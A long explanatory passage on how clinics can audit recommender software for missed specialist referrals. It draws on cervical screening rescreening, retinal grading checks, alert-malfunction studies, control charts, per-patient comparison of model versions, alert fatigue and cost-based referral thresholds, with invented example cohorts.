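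Each year, laboratories must count the negatives that a second look found to be abnormal. There seems to be no national total, but research suggests that rescreening finds much less than it should. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, write that most American laboratories that measure themselves by rescreening report sensitivities well above 95%, while large blinded studies find about 80%. The main weakness is that second readers also miss abnormal smears. In a trial they cite, rescreening caught only 30% of missed smears when any abnormality counted, and none when only the more serious grades counted.

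Renshaw and colleagues prefer to do the quick check first. In a Montreal laboratory, one screener spent 45 to 90 seconds on each of 51,792 smears, and another then examined each smear fully without knowing the first verdict. A pathologist settled any disagreement. The share of abnormal smears from the full examination that the quick check had missed gave a correction factor. For example, if the quick check catches 60% of abnormal smears, the factor is 1 / 0.6 = 1.67, and an apparent miss rate of 6% for the full examination becomes 10%. After correction, the laboratory's sensitivity was 85% in one eight-month period and 88% in the next. Individual screeners ranged from 64% to 100%.

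Auditors of a recommender could get a similar correction by mixing in records of patients known to need referral. At least two Welsh laboratories did this with slides, according to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening program. Suppose the clinic adds 50 such records, cut off at the day of the recommendation, and the reviewers flag 40. They recognise 80% of patients in need, so the 16 missed patients they found in the top group correspond to an estimated 20. The 80% is probably too high if the 50 are patients the software referred, since cases that software can spot are likely to be easier for people too.

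Reviewers also wrongly flag patients who don't need a specialist, and this error matters more when need is rare. If they flag 2% of these patients, a random sample of 300 yields about six false finds alongside the 3.3 real ones, and the estimate becomes 306 missed patients instead of 110. A second specialist should therefore confirm every find before anyone counts it.

### A quick look at everyone

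British laboratories took a different approach from American ones. *Technological advances* reports that experts recommended rechecking every negative or inadequate slide for 60 seconds rather than reviewing 10% of them at normal speed, because the quick check was as good at preventing false negatives. By 1999, all Welsh laboratories and 96% of English ones were using some form of rapid review.

With 165 hours of reviewers' time, a clinic could spend ten minutes on each of 990 records from the cohort or one minute on each of all 9,900. If the ten-minute review recognised every missed patient, it would find 11 of the 110. A one-minute review that recognised only 30% of them would find 33. The quick review finds more missed patients whenever its recognition rate is more than a tenth of the careful review's. But it also produces more false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the patients who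 don't need referral, someone would have to review another 98 records fully.

### Testing again, and working back from the outcome

Retesting a patient can find abnormal cells that the first smear failed to collect, which a second reading of the slide cannot. *Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests* describes how staff at the Christie Hospital in Manchester used retesting in the early 1970s. They retested a sample of women three months after a negative result, then applied the share who tested positive to all the women who had tested negative to estimate how many cases had been missed. This works as long as few women develop an abnormality between tests. For a recommender, inviting a random sample of patients for a blood test or an examination would find some people whose need isn't in the record, but it would cost much more per patient than reviewing records.

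The American regulation also requires laboratories to review all of a woman's available negative smears from the previous five years whenever she has a current high-grade lesion or cancer. This finds the most serious errors far more efficiently than random checks do. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, a Polish audit, identified 613 negative smears that preceded invasive cancer among about 3 million smears from 2010 to 2013. That is 2.1 per 10,000 negative results, so a random check would have had to cover about 4,800 negative smears to include one of them.

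The auditors mixed in 1,226 randomly chosen slides so that the three expert reviewers wouldn't know which women had developed cancer. But laboratories could not or would not provide some of the material, and the final analysis covered only 61% of the 613. An audit of a recommender could have the same problem if the vendor withholds the scores of suppressed recommendations or deletes them after a few weeks.

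Not every negative result before a cancer is a mistake. *Poor Cervical Cancer Screening Attendance and False Negatives* reports a blinded review in Asturias, Spain, in which experts classified 27.1% of the earlier negative smears as false negatives. Other studies put the share between 15% and 65%. The remaining smears may have missed the abnormal cells, or the cancer may have developed quickly. A clinic that traced emergency heart failure admissions back to visits where the recommender didn't show a referral should likewise expect that some of those patients didn't need one at the time.

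### Regrading normal retinal photographs

In England's diabetic eye screening, one grader can close a case if the photographs are adequate and show no disease. Taylor and Widdowson describe a safeguard in which the software automatically sends a second grader at least 10% of the image sets that graders consider normal and all of those they consider abnormal. Managers can raise the 10% for trainees or for anyone they are worried about. It is good practice for the first and second graders to agree on more than 90% of the normal sets.

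Agreement of 90% alone would be a weak safeguard, because most images graded as normal really are normal. In a 2015 PHE Screening post, *Diabetic eye screening*, the program's national grading lead therefore asks local leads to investigate every case in the sample where the first grader missed disease that needed referral.

These rules are still in force. *Diabetic eye screening pathway requirements*, which the government updated in April 2025, requires providers to run internal checks in line with the grading guidance. In Scotland, Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Diabetic eye screening* (2026) requires every regional health board to take part in a national external quality scheme. Neither country seems to publish how much missed disease its checks find.

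The 10% sample is small for a single grader. Taylor and Widdowson set a minimum of 1,000 image sets a year for most graders. If 700 of a grader's sets look normal, a second person sees 70. If 1% of the 700 contain disease that needed referral, there is about an even chance that the year's sample includes none of them. Taylor and Widdowson also point out that a program's good overall results can hide one grader's poor performance.

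The tests on images with agreed answers fill part of this gap, because they contain far more disease than ordinary screening does. Taylor and Widdowson calculate that a test needs 164 image sets, 40% of them with referable disease, to have an 80% chance of detecting a grader whose sensitivity is 80% when the target is 95%. If only 30% have referable disease, the test needs 218. They don't recommend a much higher proportion of disease, since graders who see too much of it come to expect it. The same caution applies to an audit in which half of the records belong to patients known to need referral.

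Comparing clinics can show auditors where to look first. *Diabetic eye screening*, English guidance on differences in grading outcomes, reports that the share of people graded as having no retinopathy ranged from 58% to 82% across providers in 2016–17. The reasons are unknown, and the patients themselves may have differed. But if the same recommender proposed no referral for a much larger share of similar patients at one clinic than at another, an auditor would have good reason to sample extra records from the first.

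### Showing hidden referrals to the treating clinician

A clinic could also display some low-probability referrals during ordinary care. Unlike someone reviewing the record, the treating clinician can examine the patient and ask questions, and a patient who needs a referral can get one the same day. The clinician's response gives the software feedback it was no longer receiving on this kind of recommendation. If the software picks the patients at random, this resembles the STAP algorithm's tests of predicted negatives, except that a clinician can refuse the test. Random selection also lets analysts compare patients who had a referral displayed with similar patients who didn't.

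These checks could add little to clinicians' workload. Singh and colleagues estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients would see 400 to 600 recommendations a week. If one in 100 were a low-probability referral, each clinician would see four to six a week, and 20 clinicians would review 300 in about three weeks. But Singh and colleagues think even ten seconds of form-filling per recommendation would be intolerable on a platform that shows dozens an hour.

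Most of the displayed referrals would be wrong. Only one in 90 would be necessary if they were drawn at random from the 9,900, and one in 12 or 13 if they were drawn at random from the top 1,000. *ACS* (Gui, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to control the share of wrong referrals. Its method ranks cases with known and unknown answers together and discards them one at a time from the bottom. At each step, it uses the remaining known cases to estimate what share of the remaining unknown cases would be wrong picks. It stops when the estimate falls to a limit the user has chosen, such as 80%. Experts can label discarded cases along the way, and the method can use those labels to reorder the rest without losing its guarantee.

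Gui and colleagues applied the method to drug discovery and to the output of language models, not to referral. The method requires the known cases to be comparable to the unknown ones. A random audit sample would meet this condition, but clinicians' own referrals would not. The guarantee also covers only the share of wrong picks, so a clinic could meet it without ever displaying a referral for any of the 30 low-scored patients.

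### Rejection by habit

Clinicians who learn that these suggestions are usually wrong may stop reading them. Singh and colleagues cite research identifying workload and repeated exposure as causes of alert fatigue. Suppose the clinic displays 300 referral suggestions from the top 1,000, of which 24 are necessary, and clinicians reject 90% without much thought. Two or three of the 24 patients would get a referral. The software would record 270 rejections, and if it retrains on them as ordinary feedback, it will score referral even lower.

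Accepting suggestions by habit is no better. Clinicians who accepted 95% of the same suggestions would refer 23 of the 24 patients who needed referral, along with 262 people who didn't.

Singh and colleagues suggest watching each clinician's acceptance entropy, a measure of how varied their responses are. Entropy is 1 bit for someone who accepts half of all recommendations and 0.29 bits for someone who accepts 95%. The measure works less well for low-probability referrals, because a conscientious clinician should reject most of them and would also have low entropy. Singh and colleagues also mention a study by Sivaraman and colleagues in which intensive care clinicians ignored, relied on, considered or negotiated with an AI system's sepsis advice. A clinician's response provides much information about the patient only when they consider the advice or negotiate with it.

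A sounder approach is to show the recommendations to help patients, but rely on blinded specialists to judge whether they were right. The specialists could review all 300 patients, whatever the treating clinician decided, and the developers could retrain the system on their judgments. The clinic would also have to choose whether to mark these referrals as low-probability. Marking them is honest and protects trust in the ordinary recommendations, but it also makes clinicians more likely to reject the marked referrals. Clinicians might pay more attention if the system suggested a cheap first step, such as a blood test for heart strain, instead of a cardiologist.

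### Consent and the duty to act

Clinics rarely ask patients about routine quality checks. *Diabetic eye screening pathway requirements* tells English providers to make people aware that screening programs use some of their personal information. A similar notice may be enough for tests on past records and for audits by reviewers bound by confidentiality, though the rules vary by place. Showing referral suggestions at random is harder to class as a routine check, because it can change a patient's care and is done partly to learn something. A clinic should expect an ethics committee to treat it as research. At the least, a clinician who acts on such a suggestion should be able to tell the patient why it appeared.

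Missed patients may be getting worse, so an audit of a recommender needs a named person to contact the treating clinician, and a time limit that depends on urgency, in place before it begins. The American rule on smears has a similar requirement. If a laboratory's five-year review finds a significant discrepancy that affects the woman's current care, the laboratory must notify her physician and issue an amended report. Whoever contacts the clinician can't be one of the blinded reviewers, because they have to check the whole record to see whether the patient has already seen a specialist, declined to go or died. The review also needs to be prompt, because reviewers who read records six months late will mostly find people whose best chance of early treatment has passed. The American 10% review happens before the laboratory releases the result.

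The audit results can also be used to estimate how many missed patients are still unidentified. If reviewers find 16 missed patients in 200 high-scored records, there are probably about 64 more in the 800 unread high-scored records. The clinic then has good reason to read those too, since reviewers would find about one missed patient for every 12 or 13 records. In the low-scored group, they would have to read almost 300 records to find one.

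## How can one notice what a system has stopped recommending?

An audit sample shows roughly how many patients a recommender is missing now. To notice that it has stopped recommending referral for some kinds of patients, a clinic also needs a record of the recommender's past recommendations.

Counting the entries in a log of surfaced recommendations can show that a recommendation has become less frequent, but not why. In the invented clinic whose software stopped recommending cardiology referral, the log would go from 200 of these recommendations a month to none. Perhaps fewer patients needed a cardiologist, the scores had dropped, someone had raised the threshold, or a blood test result no longer reached the software.

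### What the log should contain

A more useful log has an entry for every candidate, shown or not, with its score, the threshold, the model version and the reason for any suppression. These invented entries concern cardiology referral for one patient whose condition does not change:

| Month | Model version | Score | Threshold | Shown? | Reason for suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4.1 | 0.34 | 0.30 | Yes | |
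| April | 4.2 | 0.26 | 0.30 | No | Below threshold |
| May | 4.3 | 0.33 | 0.35 | No | Below threshold |
| June | 4.4 | 0.36 | 0.35 | No | Filter: clinician rejected the last five cardiology referrals |
| July | 4.4 | None | 0.35 | No | Not scored: heart marker result missing |

A log of only the recommendations shown would contain just the March entry. The full log shows a different reason for the missing referral in each of the next four months. Retraining lowered the score in April. In May the score would have cleared the old threshold, but someone had raised the threshold. A learned filter hid the referral in June, and in July the software had no laboratory result. The July entry exists only because the log has a line for every patient assessed, even when the software never scored a referral. Software with fixed rules has no scores, so its log should record the condition that the patient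 failed to meet.

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard for creating a record each time a medical AI model runs. Each record has nine fields, including the model version, the inputs, the outputs and any later outcomes. The outputs field covers what patients or clinicians see. Intermediate results go into an optional field, so a hospital would have a history of referrals the system generated but did not show only if it chose to record them.

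Such records were useful in a pilot at the university hospital in Bern, Switzerland, which uses a model called BEACON to warn intensive care staff of failing circulation or breathing. Clinicians had noticed frequent alarms just after admission, and the records confirmed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. Patients who later deteriorated had about the same alarm rate in that hour as patients who stayed stable, so the hospital stopped notifying physicians of first-hour alerts. The hospital suppressed these alerts deliberately and gave its reason, which staff can check later to see if it still holds.

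The records also showed that BEACON's predicted risk fell as a patient's last laboratory results aged from under 2 hours to more than 22, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A patient could therefore get a lower risk score just because nobody had repeated a blood test. Nobody at the bedside could see this problem, and to find it the researchers needed the scores and the age of the inputs, including for patients who had no alert.

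Logging everything takes storage space. The Bern pilot generated 223,840 records for 212 patients in 114 days, or more than 1,000 per patient. MedLog lets hospitals keep detailed traces for only some cases, chosen at random or because the risk is high. A clinic looking for missed referrals should choose cases at random, because a high-risk trigger would discard the traces of the low-scored patients the clinic needs to study.

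### The thyroid alert that faded away

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston for patients taking amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug that commonly causes an underactive thyroid. The alert suggested a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009, the record system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert, so it continued to check for 40.

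For the first year the change had no visible effect. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued, and new patients didn't yet qualify for an alert. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as some patients stopped the drug and others started it under the new code. In February 2013, more than three years after the change, one of the researchers was demonstrating the system to outsiders when the alert failed to appear for several test patients. Staff fixed the alert the next day.

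To estimate how many alerts were lost, the researchers fitted a trend to the periods when the alert worked, allowing for fewer alerts on weekends. The alert should have fired about 33,293 times during the fault but fired 23,519 times, so about 9,774 alerts (29%) were missing. The number of patients affected was smaller, because one patient can trigger the same alert many times.

This was a technical fault, not learned suppression. The software had learned nothing from clinicians, and correcting one code restored the alert. Learned suppression could cause the same gradual decline, but there would be no wrong code to find.

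The team then graphed the history of all 201 active alerts and found another that had stopped unnoticed. An alert for lead tests in two-year-olds had not fired for 850 days, and an estimated 176,708 alerts were missed, while similar alerts for children aged one, three and four kept working. Someone had added conditions about sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by accident, and left them blank, so no child could meet them. The hand-kept change log had no entry for this alert since 2006, and the automatic one was faulty. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to learn what the rule had contained, which is a good reason to record the version with every entry.

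By contrast, users quickly reported alerts that became too frequent. After a software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with reminders for mammograms and cholesterol tests, and many users reported the problem immediately. They were also quick to report an alert that had begun recommending aspirin-type drugs for patients already taking them.

Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the physicians in charge of such software, through a professional mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 said their organization had experienced at least one malfunction. User reports had uncovered malfunctions at 24 organizations, while only 6 had found any by reviewing performance reports. None of the 29 was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The sample was small and not representative. The survey probably also undercounts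 silent failures, because respondents could report only the malfunctions they knew about, and users mostly notice extra alerts.

Later work found similar faults elsewhere. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* analyzed 68 cases from 14 American sites. In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) described nine cases involving the way a patient takes a drug. Some of these malfunctions kept necessary alerts from appearing.

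### Tracking how often alerts fire

Hospitals can look for alerts that have stopped firing by tracking how often each one fires over time. A ranking of the most frequent alerts won't show them, because an alert that has stopped drops off the list. The Mayo Clinic review by Al Wahsh and colleagues, for example, focused on the alerts that fired most and on events where clinicians took no action.

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined five years of firing histories for 226 alert rules at a hospital in Oregon. One expert looked at a graph of each rule's history and picked out 21 that seemed abnormal. The researchers found that 4 were malfunctions and 8 were expected changes. They could not explain the other 9, partly because the system overwrote old versions of each rule.

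Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions before, and three of them had reduced or stopped the alerts. One alert reminded staff to give a flu vaccine before discharge. Analysts switched it off after each flu season, and in two years nobody switched it back on because the responsible analyst was on leave.

The researchers also tried statistical process control, which uses past data to separate ordinary variation from unusual change. Their charts flagged a rule if its count did any of the following:

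- It fell more than three standard deviations from the average.
- In two of three consecutive periods, it was more than two standard deviations away on the same side.
- It stayed on one side of the average for eight periods in a row.
- It rose or fell steadily over six periods.

The charts couldn't be used for 72 of the 226 rules, including the flu alert, because those rules lacked a stable baseline. Among the rest, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 rules that the expert considered abnormal because their graphs looked odd, a sensitivity of 95%. They also flagged 44 rules that the expert considered normal, so their positive predictive value was 29%. Only 3 of the 62 flagged rules were confirmed malfunctions.

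Partners HealthCare, the network that included Brigham and Women's, later built a broader monitoring program. It ran new and revised alerts silently for at least two weeks before clinicians saw them. This process found a malfunction or clear room for improvement in 92 (37%) of 248 alerts and reminders, although all 248 had passed formal testing. Another check after activation found problems in 45 (18%).

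An algorithm monitored about 570 active alerts and reminders for changes in pattern. In 11 months it reported 128 changes, and staff reviewed 97 of them. Only 5 required a repair, 63 were real changes that needed no action, 24 were false alarms, and 5 were still under investigation. In one case, advice on ordering scans had stopped because an outside vendor's service was down, and clinicians had seen no error message. In a test on 380 graphs, the algorithm found 75% of the changes that human reviewers had identified.

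Simple counts can be enough to notice when software stops completely. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring of 17 imaging algorithms at the Mayo Clinic. Staff noticed from control charts and a weekly email of run counts that two of the algorithms had fallen to zero runs a week. In one case, someone had changed the label on a type of brain scan, so the images no longer reached the algorithm.

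### A control chart for referrals

Kassakian and colleagues charted raw counts, which works only if the number of patients who could trigger an alert stays fairly constant. A chart of rates avoids this assumption. Suppose a health system uses a guideline search to find 1,000 patients a month who qualify for cardiology referral, and its recommender normally proposes referral for 600 of them. If the number varies only by chance, its standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 15.5. Limits set three standard deviations either side of 600 are about 554 and 646.

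| Change | Expected referrals per 1,000 eligible patients | First month expected below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A coding error removes a third of the referrals | 400 | Month 1 |
| Each monthly retraining removes 2 more | 598, then 596, then 594 and so on | Month 24 |
| Referral stops for a group that makes up 10 of the 1,000 | 594 | Never |

By the end of month 24 of the slow decline, the software has failed to propose 600 referrals. Other tests are faster. The rule about eight periods in a row has about an even chance of flagging the decline by month 14. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the monthly shortfalls instead of judging each month alone. Common settings subtract half a standard deviation from each month's shortfall and signal when the running total reaches five standard deviations. With these settings, the chart would flag the decline around month 13. *When evaluation becomes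 intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes CUSUM charts for the related purpose of tracking how often clinicians disagree with an AI model that grades the output of clinical software.

All these tests fail if analysts reset the baseline after every retraining, because each chart would then show a fall of only 2, which is far smaller than the random variation. Analysts might reset it anyway because a new version should behave differently.

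The small group is harder to protect. Losing 6 referrals a month hardly changes the total, and the rule about eight periods in a row would take about seven years on average to flag this. A separate chart for the group would flag it in the first month, because a count of zero is below the group's lower limit of just over 1. But someone has to define the group in advance. False alarms from the three-standard-deviation test need not be a great obstacle, since 50 such charts would produce only about one a year by chance alone.

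Real data are less predictable. In *KAISEN* (2026), a monitor for clinical risk models detected 40 of 48 shifts that the researchers had introduced, after about 3,000 patients on average. It also raised 27 false alarms, all in one of the three cohorts, and 7 of the 8 shifts it missed were in another. The paper therefore recommends no default setting. A practice with 20 eligible patients a month would need more than 12 years to see 3,000.

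Only an outside check, such as an audit sample, can find patients who needed a referral that the software has never proposed. No chart of the software's recommendations over time can reveal these missing referrals, because their absence causes no change in the chart.

### Who drops off the list after an update

Developers usually judge a new version of a model by its overall performance. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, show how an update can improve overall performance and still make the model worse for some patients. They simulated updates using 78,475 past emergency department visits. Three hours after each patient arrived, a model predicted whether the patient would be admitted to the hospital, and the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk went on an alert list.

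One update added laboratory results, which 83% of patients had by then. The researchers compared it with a model retrained on the original inputs alone:

| | Retrained on old inputs | Updated with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.767 | 0.802 |
| Admitted patients on the list | 35.9% | 38.4% |
| Admitted patients on the list, among those without laboratory results | 18.8% | 4.2% |

The average test set had about 889 admitted patients without laboratory results. The retrained model put about 167 of them on the list, and the updated model put about 38. For each of these patients it dropped, the updated model added about three admitted patients who did have results. At a second hospital, with 100,000 emergency stays, the retrained model listed 22.6% of admitted patients without results, and the updated model listed 4.9%.

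The updated model had mostly learned that doctors order fewer tests for patients who seem less ill. This is true on average, and its risk estimates for untested patients were more accurate than the retrained model's. But it was no better at identifying which untested patients would need admission, so it ranked nearly all of them below patients with test results. A referral recommender that gained a heart marker as a new input could likewise rank patients low if nobody had ordered the test for them.

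Siddappa and colleagues found a simple remedy, which was to reserve for untested patients the same share of the list that they had after plain retraining. This put 18.7% of admitted patients without results on the list and lowered the overall figure only from 38.4% to 38.1%. It didn't restore the share for every group. At the first hospital, the list included 11.7% of admitted Black patients without results, compared with 14.2% after plain retraining.

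The updates were simulated, so the study shows that alerts would be missed, but not that patients would be harmed. Admission is also partly a doctor's decision, and doctors may order tests because they already plan to admit someone. When the researchers predicted intensive care or death instead, the loss was smaller. After the update, the top 5% included 22.7% of the critically ill patients without test results, compared with 30.7% after retraining.

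Some updates don't even improve overall performance. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) tested the common practice of accepting any update that scores better on validation data. Across five collections of datasets, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates did the same as or worse than the old model on new data. Sunaryono proposes choosing an update on one part of the data and judging it on another. That would not have stopped the laboratory update, which did improve the overall result.

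### Comparing versions patient by patient

To find out who loses a recommendation, developers can run the old and new versions on the same records, each with its own threshold. With the invented cohort of 10,000 patients, the comparison might look like this:

| | New version proposes referral | New version doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Old version proposes referral | 80 | 20 |
| Old version doesn't | 25 | 9,875 |

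The number of proposed referrals rises from 100 to 105. Suppose specialists judge that 18 of the 20 patients who lost a referral needed it, as did 20 of the 25 who gained one. Sensitivity then rises from 45% to 46%, so the totals alone show a slight improvement. Comparing the recommendations patient by patient gives the clinic a list of the 20 who lost a referral, which is short enough to investigate easily.

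Developers should sort the 20 dropped referrals by diagnosis, clinic and missing test results. If 14 of them have no heart marker on record, the new version probably has the problem that Siddappa and colleagues describe. The clinic could keep showing these referrals until specialists have reviewed them.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a gradual decline, just as resetting a chart can. If each monthly version recommends referral for 2 fewer patients per 1,000, each change looks trivial, but after a year the software recommends referral for 24 fewer per 1,000. Developers should keep an older version and compare new ones with it too.

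### When fewer alerts meant better care

A fall in recommendations can also be an improvement. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes a COVID alert at the University of Rochester Medical Center in New York. It interrupted clinicians when they opened the chart of a patient with possible symptoms and prompted them to order infection precautions. It fired about 8,200 times a week, yet only 23% of admitted patients with symptoms had the right precautions ordered.

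The hospitals first added a button for staff who weren't treating the patient, and the number of alerts went up. They then required two symptoms instead of one. This reduced alerts, but the share of patients with precautions also fell, to 14%. Finally, they removed the alert from emergency, inpatient and urgent care areas. When a doctor there ordered a COVID test for a patient with symptoms, the software added the precautions to the same order.

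Alerts fell to about 1,450 a week, more than 80% below the starting level, and the share of patients with precautions rose to 61%. The average delay of about 20 minutes between ordering the test and ordering precautions disappeared. The study had no comparison group, and vaccination and the spread of the virus were changing at the same time. Still, the improvement came immediately after the redesign.

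The number of alerts fell after both the second and the third change, but care got worse after one and better after the other. The hospitals could tell the difference only because they also measured how many patients had precautions. A clinic that sees a drop in proposed referrals should investigate it before deciding the software is at fault. It can check whether the number of eligible patients has changed, look up the recorded reasons for suppression, and have specialists read the records of some patients for whom the software would previously have proposed a referral.

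### What the rules require

In 2015, US officials proposed that certified record systems be able to log how users respond to decision support. Wright and colleagues supported the idea but also wanted monitoring tools that work across patients, so that hospitals could detect malfunctions themselves.

Medical device law is broader. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to gather and analyze data on a device's performance and safety throughout its lifetime, and Great Britain has had similar rules in force since June 2025. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. These rules apply only to software that legally qualifies as a medical device, and they don't specify how to count the patients it failed to refer.

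## How many unnecessary referrals are worth accepting to find one missed patient?

A recommender that misses fewer patients will usually also refer more people who don't need a specialist. The main objection to accepting these extra referrals is that specialists have limited time. NHS England's *Integrated performance report* (2026) put the waiting list for planned hospital care at 7.11 million patients in March 2026, so an unnecessary referral can delay someone else's treatment. The tests that follow a referral can also do harm. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis. Every extra suggestion on the screen also takes some of the clinician's attention away from the others.

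Health services already accept many referrals of people who turn out not to have the suspected disease. In November 2025, 16,689 people on England's fast-track cancer pathways learned that they had cancer and 252,454 learned that they didn't, according to NHS England's *FDS Activity and Performance by End Reason and Suspected Tumour, November 2025* (2026). That is about 15 people without cancer for each person with it. The ratio was below 5 for suspected lung cancer and about 36 for suspected gynecological cancer.

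### What extra alerts do to attention

Alert fatigue has two common explanations. Clinicians may get more alerts than they can sort through, or they may grow used to a particular alert and stop noticing it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts received by 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York.

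The results for reminders mostly supported the first explanation:

- With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any given reminder.
- With each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats (the same reminder for the same patient in the same year), they became 10% less likely to accept one.
- The number of patients or visits a clinician had made no clear difference.
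- Only one of six new reminders showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall. It was for flu vaccination, and patients seen late in the season had often had the vaccine elsewhere.

An earlier trial that Ancker and colleagues cite did find that clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell over 36 weeks, from about 50% to about 35%.

The New York study was observational, and clinicians who got more reminders may have differed in other ways. But if the association is causal, it gives a rough estimate of how much extra referral suggestions would reduce acceptance of reminders. Suppose each of the 10,000 patients in the invented cohort makes one visit. Suggesting referral for another 1,000 of them adds 0.1 reminders per visit, which would lower acceptance of all reminders by about 3.5% (0.7^0.1 = 0.965). Suggesting it for all 9,900 patients for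 whom the system doesn't already suggest referral would lower acceptance by about 30%.

Repeated recommendations are the easiest to cut. After clinicians rejected a reminder once, they rejected 88% of its later appearances for the same patient. A recommender could hold back a rejected referral until something in the patient's record changes, as long as it logs the earlier rejection as the reason.

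### A simulation of referring too few and too many

Huang, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Hospital Overwhelm During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, simulated the effect of referral errors on a whole health system. Their model reproduces the COVID wave in Shanghai at the end of 2022. In the model, some sick people see a primary care doctor first and others go straight to a hospital. Patients a full hospital can't treat go home, where they are more likely to get worse.

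| Referrals from primary care, as a share of patients who need hospital care | Hospital specialist availability |
|---|---|
| 80% (a fifth of those in need missed) | 63% |
| 100% (no errors) | 61% |
| 120% (a fifth too many referred) | 60% |

Over-referral lowered availability, the share of patients arriving at the hospital whom its doctors could treat, by only one percentage point, while under-referral added 3,265 deaths, an increase of 19%. Huang and colleagues recommend a referral rate of 110%.

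Some of this follows from the model's assumptions, including that patients get worse more often without treatment. The researchers estimated how many people see a primary care doctor first, and they checked the results against news reports because accurate infection counts no longer existed. Referrals may also affect crowding less in Shanghai than in countries where patients need one to see a specialist.

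The bigger problem here is that the simulated over-referral was very mild. A rate of 120% means one unnecessary referral for every five necessary ones. Finding missed patients in the cohort would take at least 11 unnecessary referrals for each necessary one, far more than the simulation tested.

### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a patient needs referral, C_FP the harm from an unnecessary referral and C_FN the harm from a missed one. Each harm is how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one for the same patient. Both are measured in the same unit and can include damage to health, money spent and delays for other people.

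Referring the patient has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the referral may be unnecessary. Not referring has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Referral is the better choice when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed referral is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary one, the threshold is 1 / 21, or 4.8%. Among patients exactly at the threshold, 20 referrals would be unnecessary for each necessary one, so referring them all is as bad as referring none.

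In England, NICE generally recommends an urgent cancer referral when a patient's risk of cancer is at least 3%, which implies that missing a cancer is about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. Its guideline group chose 3% after considering the financial costs and clinical harms, and set a lower threshold for children. Some patients who qualify have a risk much higher than 3%, which helps explain why there were 15 unnecessary referrals for each cancer found in November 2025, rather than 32.

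Lowering a risk threshold can make only a few more patients eligible for referral at first, and then many more. Moore, Price and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of changing risk thresholds on the number of people*, searched the records of 150,921 English patients aged 40 or over for signs of 11 cancers. Compared with a 3% threshold, a 2% threshold would make 8% more patients eligible for urgent investigation, and a 1% threshold would make 136% more eligible. For cancers of the esophagus and stomach, the number would rise from 140 to 3,342 per 100,000 people. They did not estimate how many lives either change would save.

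The rule works only if p is accurate. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every patient's predicted risk by 10 leaves the AUC unchanged, because patients are still ranked in the same order. But a patient with a true risk of 40% would then have a predicted risk of 4% and, at a threshold of 4.8%, would not be referred. If a recommender is trained on clinicians' responses, its score may also estimate the chance that a clinician accepts the referral rather than the chance that the patient needs it.

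### Net benefit in the cohort

Net benefit puts necessary and unnecessary referrals on one scale. For n patients and a threshold t,

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

The weight t / (1 − t) equals C_FP / C_FN, the same ratio as before. At a threshold of 4.8% the weight is 1/20, so 20 unnecessary referrals cancel out the benefit of one necessary referral.

Referring the cohort's 1,000 highest-scored patients without a surfaced referral would find 80 who need a specialist, at the price of 920 unnecessary referrals, or 11.5 for each patient found. Referring the other 8,900 would find 30, at the price of 8,870 unnecessary referrals, or about 296 for each patient found. The table gives net benefit per 10,000 patients:

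| Cost of a miss, in unnecessary referrals | Current 100 referrals only | Add the top 1,000 | Refer everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88 | −16 | −1,760 |
| 20 | 89.5 | 123.5 | −290 |
| 32 | 89.7 | 140.9 | −106 |
| 300 | 90.0 | 166.9 | 167.3 |

If missing a patient is 20 times as bad as making an unnecessary referral, adding the top 1,000 is as good as finding 34 more patients with no unnecessary referrals. Referring everyone becomes the best policy only if a miss is about 300 times as bad.

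A real clinic would have to estimate these numbers from an audit. The audit that split 300 records between the two groups measured sensitivity poorly, but it is more useful for this decision. The estimated rate of need among the 8,900 was no more than 3.6%, below the 4.8% that would justify referral at a ratio of 20, so the clinic can rule out referring that whole group. For the top group, the interval was 4.3% to 13.4%, so referring that group is probably worthwhile.

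The figure of 11.5 is also an average. Suppose the higher-scored half of the top 1,000 contains 65 of the 80 patients and the lower half contains 15. The lower half would then produce about 32 unnecessary referrals for each patient found. If the clinic accepts at most 20, it should refer only the higher half, even though the average for the whole group is below that limit.

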